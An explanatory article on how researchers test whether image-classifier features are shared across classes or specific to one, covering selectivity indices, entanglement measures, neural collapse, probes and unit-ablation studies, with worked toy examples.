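# Shared and class-specific features in image classifiers: how attempts to isolate one class's features are tested

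## What it means for classes to share features

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. These labels, such as "bus", "beagle" or "digital clock", are called classes. ImageNet, a photo collection that many experiments in this field use, has 1,000 classes. CUB-2011, a smaller collection, has 200, all birds. To choose between classes, a network learns to detect visual patterns such as wheels, fur or water. A feature is the network's internal representation of such a pattern.

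Researchers have long tried to isolate the features that belong to one class, whether to explain a decision, find a fault in the network, or delete a class without harming the rest. This is difficult because classes can share features. A wheel, for example, is evidence for both a car and a bus. A feature can therefore matter a great deal to a class without being specific to it, and several common tests give the same result whether the feature is shared or specific.

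### From a picture to a score

Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. Each filter slides across the image and computes how well the patch at each position matches its weights. The output is a map of activations, high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Later layers apply their filters to the maps from earlier layers, so simple patterns combine into complicated ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced one such combination in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, where a car detector responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

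The output of one filter is a channel. Averaging the channel's map over the whole image gives a single number, and a channel with its map averaged in this way is a unit. By the end of the convolutional layers a picture has shrunk to a list of unit activations, 2,048 of them in the widely used ResNet-50. A final linear layer then computes one score per class:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

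Here $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that connects this unit to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score (also called a logit). The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every class doesn't change them.

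*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) describes a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. In this description, all 1,000 ImageNet classes use the same 2,048 numbers from the extractor, and "bus" differs from "car" only in its last-layer weights and constant.

### A bus, a car and a bird

Three features and three classes are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a classifier detects a wheel, a row of windows and a feather, with one unit for each, and computes these scores:

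- car = 2 × wheel − 1 × row
- bus = 2 × wheel + 2 × row
- bird = 2 × feather

A picture of a bus has wheel = 1, row = 1 and feather = 0. The classifier gives the bus class a score of 4, car 1 and bird 0. The next step is to switch off one feature at a time and compute the scores again. Researchers call this ablation, a word that also covers masking part of the image.

| Bus picture | Car | Bus | Bird | Lead of bus over car |
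|---|---|---|---|---|
| with everything | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| without the wheel | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| without the row | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the wheel halves the bus score, from 4 to 2, so the wheel is an important feature for the bus. But the car score also falls by 2, so the bus stays 3 points ahead of the car. Removing the row also lowers the bus score to 2, but it raises the car score to 2, so the two classes tie. After the softmax, the probability of "bus" is 94% for the full picture, 84% without the wheel and 47% without the row. The roughly 10 percentage points that "bus" loses without the wheel go to "bird", and none go to "car".

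Subtracting car from bus leaves 3 × row, because the wheel terms cancel. Subtracting bird from bus leaves 2 × wheel + 2 × row − 2 × feather, which keeps the full wheel term.

### Exclusive and discriminative features

The wheel in this example is a shared feature because the network uses it as evidence for two or more classes. The row of windows is an exclusive feature, or "class-specific" in the strict sense, because the network uses it as evidence for only one class. A discriminative feature only has to raise one class's score relative to another specified class. The wheel is discriminative for the bus against the bird, but not against the car.

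Whether a feature is shared or exclusive depends on which other classes are in the list. If we add a tram with a score of 3 × row, the bus picture gives the tram 3 points, and the bus still wins with 4. The row of windows is no longer exclusive to the bus, although none of the bus's weights changed. The row still favours the bus over the car, but it favours the tram over the bus. Bus minus tram is 2 × wheel − 1 × row, so the wheel keeps the bus ahead.

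Philosophers used the idea of a named alternative well before anyone applied it to classifiers. They ask why one thing, the fact, is the case rather than another, the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) credits the first clear definition to Hesslow, who defined the explanation as a property that the fact has and the foils lack.

In trained networks, a feature can strongly support a class but do much less to distinguish it from a similar one. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, extracted ten visual concepts from a ResNet-50's activations on beagle images and divided the beagle's lead over a rival class among them. Against the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several of the strongest beagle concepts also raised the foxhound's score, which partly cancelled their contribution to the beagle's lead. One of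 the ten favoured the foxhound on balance. More of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which is easier to distinguish from it.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated a 2022 experiment on nine networks, changing the pixels of an image slightly in the direction given by an explanation. Changes based on the class score alone raised that score, but to raise the class's probability and the network's accuracy, the changes also had to take the strongest rival classes into account. Similarly, in the bus example, painting more wheel into the picture adds as much to the car's score as to the bus's.

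Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) point out in *CASE* that the features raising one class's score may also raise another's, so raising a score shows that a feature supports a class but not that it is specific to that class. They look for features that support a class but none of its contrast classes, the few classes that the network most often confuses with it. This criterion is stricter than comparing the class with a single named rival, but a feature that meets it may still be shared with a class outside the contrast set.

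### Why sharing is the normal case

Classes share features partly because a network can have fewer filters than classes. ResNet-18 has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If each filter were used for only one class, at least 488 classes would have no filter in that layer.

Some classifiers are designed so that classes must share features. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, built one that represents each of the 200 CUB-2011 birds by exactly five features from a pool of 50, so each feature is used by 20 classes on average. No two classes may have the same five features, but they may share four. In an example with dogs, the Rottweiler and the Doberman differ in a single feature, which responds to the head. That feature distinguishes the two breeds but isn't exclusive to one class, because other classes also use it, as they do every feature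 in the design.

Ease of learning also favors shared features. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector for a simple pattern common to several classes is easier to learn than a detector for a whole class. A network trained to classify well will therefore tend to learn to detect wheels before it learns to detect anything specific to buses.

Features exclusive to one class are not always informative. In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues criticise an earlier design, PIP-Net, whose features often connect to only one class. Many of these, they say, simply detect the class. A "bus feature" of this kind indicates that an image shows a bus but doesn't explain how the network recognises one.

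### Three things that go by the name of entanglement

Papers on this subject often say that classes are "entangled" and mean different things by it.

Sometimes "shared" describes filters, meaning that one filter responds to images of many classes and the network uses many filters to recognize each class. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, call this "filter-class entanglement" and try to reduce it, though they acknowledge that several classes usually share a high-level feature.

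Other authors describe sharing in terms of the geometry of a layer. Each image becomes a point whose coordinates are the layer's activations, and each class becomes a cloud of points. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, define entanglement as how close points of the same class are compared with points of different classes. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, tracks the cat and dog classes through a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Up to the end of the network's first stage, the two clouds are no further apart than they would be with shuffled labels. From the second stage on, they are separated by more than expected by chance. Researchers often track such separation with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on one layer's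 activations. Its accuracy is usually higher in deeper layers.

The third usage concerns evidence in a single image. Heatmap methods colour the parts of an image that matter most for a given class. Williamson and colleagues applied several popular methods to a network's top two predicted classes for the same image. Many produced nearly the same map for both, so the same patch of the image seemed to support both classes.

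None of these three conditions guarantees another. Two classes can share a filter and still form separate clouds. In the bus example, both classes use the wheel unit, but the point for a bus (wheel 1, row 1) is far from the point for a car without a row of windows (wheel 1, row 0). Two classes can also rely on the same patch of an image without sharing a filter, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, and different units can respond to different patterns in the same place. For experiments that remove or change something inside a network, the useful definition is that two classes are entangled when their internal representations overlap, so that changing what one class uses also changes the other.

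Entanglement may also be useful. Frosst and colleagues measured how much classes overlapped in the last block of a network as it trained on CIFAR-10. After an early drop, overlap rose again in the hidden layers but kept falling in the block's output layer. They interpreted the rise as a sign that the hidden layers were finding features common to several classes. When they trained networks to keep their hidden layers entangled, average test accuracy improved slightly on all four datasets they tried, for instance from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

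### One pattern for two classes, or two patterns in one unit

A unit that responds to both cars and buses may detect wheels, a feature the two classes share. A unit that responds to both cars and dogs may instead be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns, such as wheels and dog faces. Because each unit is active for two classes, both can have equally low scores on the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's mean response to the class that activates it most with its mean response to all the others.

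Olah and colleagues described an early example, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite it showed eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, "not some subtle shared feature". In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues found similar units in ResNets, including one for hairy dogs and mazes, as well as units that responded to only one thing, such as lines or coral. Sharing units lets a network store more features than it has units, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture.

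A channel that matters to two classes may respond to one pattern they share or to a different pattern in each. To distinguish these cases, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, record which channels in the preceding layer drive the channel on images of each class. They then compare the two profiles by cosine similarity, which equals 1 for identical profiles. The profiles should be similar if the pattern is shared and different if the patterns are unrelated. Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 matters to "digital clock" and to "cauliflower", and its profiles have a similarity of 0.47. This is only just below the cut-off of 0.5, so the score alone is weak evidence that the patterns are unrelated. The stronger evidence is that when the researchers split the channel in two, one half responded to clocks and the other to cauliflowers.

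In the MonoQPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues built a test whose answer was known in advance. They merged the 200 bird classes with a collection of car models, assuming that birds and cars share no visual concept except colour. Under that assumption, any feature used for both bird and car classes must combine at least two patterns. Their network learned such features, and their method split every one cleanly into a bird part and a car part.

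There is no such guarantee with ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, a feature in this type of network serves about 100 classes on average, and the same authors remark that no human could name a single concept equally important to 100 classes. A unit may therefore look polysemantic only because its one pattern has no name. To avoid relying on names, they test whether the network predicts better after the split. On ImageNet it did. To include the right class 88% of the time, the split network needed lists of candidate classes 66% as long as the original network's.

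Removing a unit can harm two classes even when they share no feature. For example, switching off a unit that responds to both wheels and dog faces harms recognition of both cars and dogs. Separating the two features would fix this, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. But cars and buses both have wheels, so removing a wheel feature can still harm both classes after it has been separated from dog faces.

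A feature's strong response to pictures of buses also does not establish that the network uses the feature to classify them as buses. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, counts a neuron that responds to two concepts as polysemantic only if interventions on its activation change the network's behaviour for both.

### Four questions for an isolated feature

One test is whether removing a feature hurts the class. The wheel passes, since removing it lowers the bus score from 4 to 2. In real networks a failure is hard to interpret, because other features may compensate for the missing one. Wong and colleagues removed the ten most heavily weighted features of each ImageNet class, and an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 55.2% of pictures correctly, down from 74.0%. When they replaced the decision layer with a sparse one, which uses only a few dozen features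 per class, the same removal cut accuracy from 72.2% to 10.8%.

Removing a feature specific to one class should spare the other classes. The wheel feature fails this test because the car loses 2 points along with the bus. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. In an experiment in *SALVE* (2025), suppressing a "tower" feature common to churches and petrol pumps harmed only the classification of petrol pumps, since the classifier could still recognise churches from other features.

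To test whether a feature is sufficient to produce the class, we keep that feature and remove everything else. In the three-class version, the row alone gives the bus a score of 2, the bird 0 and the car −1, so the answer is still "bus". With the wheel alone, bus and car tie. Wong and colleagues also ran this test, keeping only the top ten features per class. Accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse layer but only 58.5% with the ordinary one, hardly more than the 55.2% that the remaining features alone gave. In an ordinary network, then, a short list of top features poorly represents what the class depends on.

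One test of a result is whether it beats a control, a comparison run that should fail if the method measures what it claims to. Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so the damage from removing the chosen features should be compared with the damage from removing a random set of the same size. Visser and colleagues made this comparison for 202 pairs of ImageNet classes and found that removing their two top-ranked concepts changed one class's lead over the other more than removing two random concepts did. Shuffling the labels gives a stricter control. If a method still finds "bus features" when the label "bus" has been assigned at random, those features are a product of the method and aren't evidence about buses.

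## Measuring overlap in trained networks

Researchers can measure overlap without changing the network by running labelled pictures through it and recording which parts respond to which classes. This takes less work than removing a feature or keeping only that feature. Researchers have measured overlap this way in single units, sets of filters, whole layers and the weights of the last layer. Their results can look contradictory, mostly because the studies measure different things.

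### The class selectivity index

Neuroscientists have long used indices that describe how strongly a nerve cell prefers one stimulus to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted such an index to the units of a classifier. They average a unit's activation over all the test pictures of each class, which gives one mean per class. If $m_1$ is the highest of these means and $m_2$ is the average of all the others, the class selectivity index is

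$$SI = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

A unit's class selectivity index is 0 if its mean response is the same for every class, and 1 if only one class activates it. Morcos and colleagues found that the index rises with depth in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, so deeper units look more specific to one class.

The trouble lies in $m_2$. Take a unit whose mean response is 0.9 to cars, 0.6 to buses and 0 to eight other classes. Cars and buses plainly share this unit. But $m_2$ spreads the bus response over nine classes, which leaves only 0.067, and the index comes out at 0.86. Adding more classes that don't activate the unit pushes it higher still:

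| Classes in the list | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.0006 | 0.999 |

The unit's response to buses is the same in every row. In general, a unit that responds equally to $k$ classes out of $C$, and not at all to the rest, has an index of $(C-k)/(C+k-2)$. A unit that responds equally to 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores 0.82, slightly more than one that responds equally to two classes out of ten, which scores 0.80. A unit can therefore have a high index even when many classes share it, and comparing values between datasets with different numbers of classes makes little sense. Researchers still use the index. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) computes it in the same way, averaging over all the remaining classes, so it has the same problem.

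The index can also be too low. Suppose a unit responds with 1.0 to buses and 0.5 to every other class. Its index is only 0.33, far below that of the unit shared by cars and buses, even though buses are the only class that stands out.

Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low selectivity index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class and so counts information about several classes. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether units have become more informative about class. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity of units in their CIFAR-10 networks but raised the units' mutual information.

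### Misses and false alarms

A class mean also doesn't show how a unit responds to individual pictures. For example, a unit that responds with 1 to 80% of bus pictures and to 1% of the pictures in every other class, and with 0 to the rest, has an index of 0.98. In a test set of 1,000 classes with 50 pictures each, it responds to 40 bus pictures and about 500 others, so over nine tenths of the pictures that activate it belong to other classes.

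Real networks have units like this. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several selectivity measures on a large set of units in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and concluded that the index gives "misleadingly high estimates". The most selective units failed to respond to many pictures of their class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or both. The same was true of units that earlier work had described as object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

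One alternative is precision, the share of a unit's most strongly activating pictures that belong to a single class. It can diverge from the index. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests one reason, that being active very rarely can give a unit a high index but doesn't raise its precision. But the AlexNet comparison found precision misleadingly high as well.

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also starts from the most strongly activating pictures. It weights their class labels by activation and reports a score and a list of the classes involved. For studying sharing, a list such as "car, bus" is much more useful than a single number, but it depends on how many pictures are included. If cars activate a unit at 0.9 on average and buses at 0.6, the top pictures may all be cars, which would leave buses off the list. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014)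 had already made the general objection in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. If a filter's ten strongest pictures are all cats, we don't know how the filter responds to other cats.

### Comparing the filters of two classes

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether networks contain "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for hypothetical nerve cells that each respond to only one specific thing, such as your grandmother's face. A filter of this kind would respond strongly to every picture of one class and to nothing else. They examined the 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer of an ImageNet network, using objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, a photo collection with 20 classes. They found filters close to this ideal for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats.

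For each class, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the filter responses, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and retrained the classifier on only the top-ranked filters. Most classes needed many filters to reach 90% of full performance. "Person" needed 15 and "bus" needed 40, while "cow" and "sofa" needed 100 each.

They then took the 50 top-ranked filters for each class and counted how many each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 out of 256 filters would share about ten (19.5%) on average. The researchers reported little overlap between classes, though related classes were more likely to share filters.

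This old result is easy to overinterpret. The 20 lists of 50 have 1,000 entries in total but draw on only 256 filters, so each filter appears in about four lists on average. Even if the entries were spread as evenly as possible across the filters, two classes would share nearly eight filters on average. Average overlap therefore can't fall far below the ten filters expected by chance, and "little overlap" here cannot mean that each class has its own filters.

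The ranking also ignored the sign of the weights. In the bus example from the previous section, the row of windows has a weight of 2 for the bus and −1 for the car. A filter with weights like these could easily be in both lists, although it is evidence for one class and against the other. So some of the overlap the researchers found may come from such filters rather than from features that are evidence for both classes.

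### The soft nearest neighbor loss

Counting filters one by one doesn't show how they work together. Frosst and colleagues measured entanglement over a whole layer, using the distances between the points that represent the pictures. They used the soft nearest neighbor loss, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton had introduced in 2007, and added an adjustable temperature.

Imagine choosing a random neighbour for a point, with near points much more likely than far ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this neighbour has the same class, averaged over all the points in a batch. For $b$ points $x_i$ with classes $y_i$,

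$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The researchers avoided picking a value by using whichever temperature gives the lowest loss.

Suppose $T = 1$ and a bus has only two neighbors, another bus at a squared distance of 1 and a car at a squared distance of 4. The chance of choosing the other bus is 95%, so this point contributes 0.05 to the loss. If the car were also at a squared distance of 1, the chance would fall to 50% and the contribution would rise to 0.69. With ten equally common classes completely mixed together, the loss is about 2.3. The loss can be low even when a class forms several separate, pure clusters instead of a single one.

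The researchers used this loss to measure the rise in overlap described in the previous section, which occurred in every layer of the last block of a CIFAR-10 ResNet except the output layer. When they averaged the loss over each block, it stayed level or rose in the first three blocks and fell in the last. The last block's average could fall only if the drop in the output layer outweighed the rises in the other layers, so a block's average can hide a rise in most of its layers. A small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed no rise. Frosst and colleagues think this is probably because digits are already easy to separate as raw pixels.

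Shared features could explain the rise, as the researchers think, but distances depend on every unit in the layer, including those that respond to the background or the lighting. Images of a bus and a car on the same street may be close because their backgrounds match rather than because both vehicles have wheels. Even when the images are close, a linear classifier may separate them easily if one unit detects the bus's row of windows.

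### Interference in the last layer

Overlap between classes is easier to interpret in the last layer, where each class has its own weight vector. If two of these vectors point in similar directions, a change in activations that raises one class's score also tends to raise the other's. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when raising one score tends to lower the other.

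Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, take the absolute value of this cosine and average it over all pairs of classes. They call the result interference. If a layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the class vectors can't all be at right angles, so some interference is unavoidable. (Superposition is the general name for storing more features than a layer has dimensions.) To control it, the researchers inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

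| Dimensions | Dimensions per class | Interference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 97.2% |

Interference falls by four fifths as the layer widens, and accuracy hardly changes. The network can evidently classify well with heavily overlapping class vectors.

Simple geometry accounts for nearly all of these figures, so they are a poor measure of how much the classes have in common. Ten vectors spaced evenly around a circle have an average absolute cosine of 0.61. For ten vectors spread as far apart as possible in ten dimensions, the average is 0.11. Both are within 0.01 of the measured values. Even spacing takes no account of what the classes look like, so ten classes with nothing in common would produce much the same numbers.

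Knowing which pairs of classes lie close together is more informative. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, from five random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the pattern of cosines was similar from run to run, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 depending on the width of the narrow layer, and "cat" tended to be near "dog". They take this to mean that the arrangement is determined by the data, specifically by which classes share visual features.

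However, one experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that classes can share features even when their class vectors are about evenly spaced. They started from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class vectors were then about evenly spaced, in an order that varied at random between runs. Yet the network presumably still detected features that cats and dogs share, such as fur. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes the network mistakes for each other. If so, a network that makes almost no mistakes would have no consistent order, whatever features its classes share.

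Two classes can share a feature even when the cosine between their weights is 0. In the bus example, the cosine between the car and bus weights is 0.32. If we change the car's weight for the row of windows from −1 to −2, the cosine becomes exactly 0. The two classes then no longer interfere, but the wheel still adds 2 points to each.

### Neural collapse

The even spacing in the pretrained transformer is an example of neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented in image classifiers. This collapse appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. In the layer that feeds the class scores, the points of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equal in length and move as far apart as possible, until the cosine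 between any two is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, or −0.11 for ten classes. Each class's weight vector lines up with that class's mean, and the network in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several conditions that the full pattern needs, including equally large classes, training that continues after the training error reaches zero, and at most one more class than there are dimensions. A ResNet-18 has 512 units before its class scores, which is too few dimensions to space 1,000 ImageNet classes perfectly evenly, while a ResNet-50 has enough.

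A collapsed last layer looks like the ideal result for anyone who wants class-specific features, since each class has one tight cluster and all the clusters are far apart. But it reveals very little about the layers before it. Suppose one layer detects wheels and rows of windows, and the next layer computes two new units from them, with negative results set to zero:

- bus unit = wheel + row − 1
- car unit = wheel − row

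A bus (wheel 1, row 1) gives 1 on the bus unit and 0 on the car unit. A car (wheel 1, row 0) gives 0 on the bus unit and 1 on the car unit. In this second layer the classes have collapsed perfectly, and each unit has a selectivity index of 1. If we remove the wheel feature from the first layer, both units go to 0 for both pictures. Both classes therefore depend on a shared feature, which the second layer's activations did not reveal.

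The theory of neural collapse doesn't rule this out either. The proofs that collapse is the optimal outcome assume that the layers before the last can compute any function, as Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. The proofs therefore don't constrain which features the network uses to reach collapse. The CIFAR-10 measurements by Frosst and colleagues are consistent with this, since the classes separated in the output layer while mixing increased in the layers just before it.

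### Reading confusions at every layer

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) use linear probes in *The Confusion is Real* to find out which classes a network's earlier layers keep apart. Their method, GRAPHIC, trains a probe on the output of each block of the network, tests the probe on pictures it hasn't seen, and records how often it mistakes each class for each other class. They draw the results as a graph, with an arrow from one class to another for each kind of mistake, then use an algorithm to group classes that have many arrows between them.

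The probe can learn from the true labels or from the labels the network predicts. With the true labels, its accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at that layer. With the predicted labels, its mistakes reflect what the network has learned so far, and Fröhlich and colleagues prefer these labels for studying confusions.

A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was right only 3% of the time after one pass through the data. Most of its wrong answers were a few classes, such as "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". Changing the order of the training pictures changed which classes these were, so the early confusions are not evidence of shared features. By the end of training, with accuracy at 70%, the graph had recognisable groups, including trees and people. Earlier layers had more confusions and less distinct groups than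 the last layer.

In the ResNet-50, the classes became steadily easier to separate throughout training. In a vision transformer, the early layers separated the classes better at first, then worse as training went on. This later decline resembles the rise in overlap that Frosst and colleagues had seen with a different measure. The transformer showed the same pattern in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers, and on a second dataset.

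Some classes are confused because of what else appears in their photographs, not because the objects look alike. In an early layer of the ResNet-50, the probe often classified flatfish as men, but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish pictures show an angler holding up his catch, so the two classes share features because both sets of pictures include men.

Confusion is nevertheless a poor guide to how much two classes share, because a probe confuses classes when it detects too little difference between them. Cars and buses both have wheels, headlights and windscreens, but a probe may never confuse them if the layer also represents a bus's row of windows. The graph therefore shows pairs that lack a good discriminative feature and omits pairs that share a lot but differ in one obvious way.

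### Response and use

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose we add a unit for road surface to the bus example and give it a weight of 0 for every class. It would respond to cars and buses and hardly ever to birds. It could have a high selectivity index, and a probe could use it to separate vehicles from birds, but removing it would not change any class score. In the last layer we could see this from the weights, but the effect of a unit in an earlier layer depends on how the later layers use its output. A probe can't show whether the network uses a unit, because the researcher trains the probe separately and it picks up any helpful pattern in the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

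To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes. Fröhlich and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 that often misclassified maples as oaks. The maples in CIFAR-100 tend to have red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks are mostly green, so they recoloured the leaves in ten pictures, five of each tree. One maple that had been classified as an oak was then classified correctly, and the probability of "oak" fell for all the recoloured oaks. Ten pictures is a small sample, but this is better evidence that the network uses leaf colour than the arrows in the graph.

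Stevinson and colleagues also altered the pixels of images by amounts too small for a person to notice. In one case, an alteration that made a transformer classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the layer had only two dimensions for ten classes, the angles between class vectors predicted such side effects well, with an average correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, so the angles are a poor predictor of these side effects when the layer has as many dimensions as classes.

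Altering a picture can show that the network uses leaf colour, but researchers have to switch units off to identify which ones are involved. When Morcos and colleagues switched units off, they found that highly selective units were no more important than the others.

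## Removing single units

Morcos and colleagues switched off one unit at a time by fixing its output at zero for every picture, then measured how much the network's loss on test pictures rose. Loss is a measure of error that also takes into account the confidence of the predictions. They tested a small network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

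On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the researchers found no relationship in the later layers. They suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them to understand how networks work may be misleading. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result might not apply to a unit that detects wheels.

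### Damage to each class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but recorded the loss of accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene. A unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

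Both results hold because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Each of the 365 classes has the same number of test pictures, so removing a unit could take one class from 100% accuracy to zero and lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. Removing a unit greatly lowers overall accuracy only when many classes depend on it, which is unlikely for a unit that responds to few classes.

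Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. Two members of the original team replied in a review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). They accepted the correlation but called it "relatively weak". Its magnitude was about 0.22, which would account for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity does help to predict which class a unit's removal harms most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks, and using selectivity alone, it correctly identified the worst-hit class for 38% of the units in two other networks.

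Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered another explanation for the dispute. In their small, fully connected networks, selectivity tended to rise with depth, but removing units from early layers did more damage because later layers depend on them. When they ranked the units of all layers together, the selective ones therefore looked unimportant. Within a single layer, however, removing the most selective units usually did more damage than removing random ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It probably explains only part of the dispute, since Morcos and colleagues had also looked at each layer separately. The pattern was also less clear in networks with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues had used in their convolutional networks.

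Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units barely lowered it.

A unit's largest drop is picked from 365 classes, so it will be large even for a unit that is not especially important to any class. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a weighted mixture of all the units in the layer. Removing a real unit caused a larger drop in the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. So class information is concentrated in individual units, at least in the networks they tested.

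### Who else loses accuracy

Removing a single unit can hurt several classes. A bed is evidence for both a youth hostel and a bedroom, and removing the bed unit hurt both classes. Removing the waterfall unit also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the three classes hurt most by the removal of a wheel unit all have wheels as important parts. The largest drop measures the damage to only one class, so it doesn't show whether a unit is shared. If removing one unit lowers "bus" by 20 points and "car" by 19, and removing another lowers "bus" by 20 and doesn't affect "car", both units get the same value.

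Measuring the accuracy drop for every class shows whether removing a unit harms one class or several. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a tiny network trained on MNIST, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. When unit 19 was removed, nearly all the loss in accuracy was in a single class.

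Bau, Zhu and colleagues followed up in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) with a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene types. They tested how well it could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing scores 50%. The four most important units for this class, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. With only those 20 units left in the layer, accuracy was still 77.7%.

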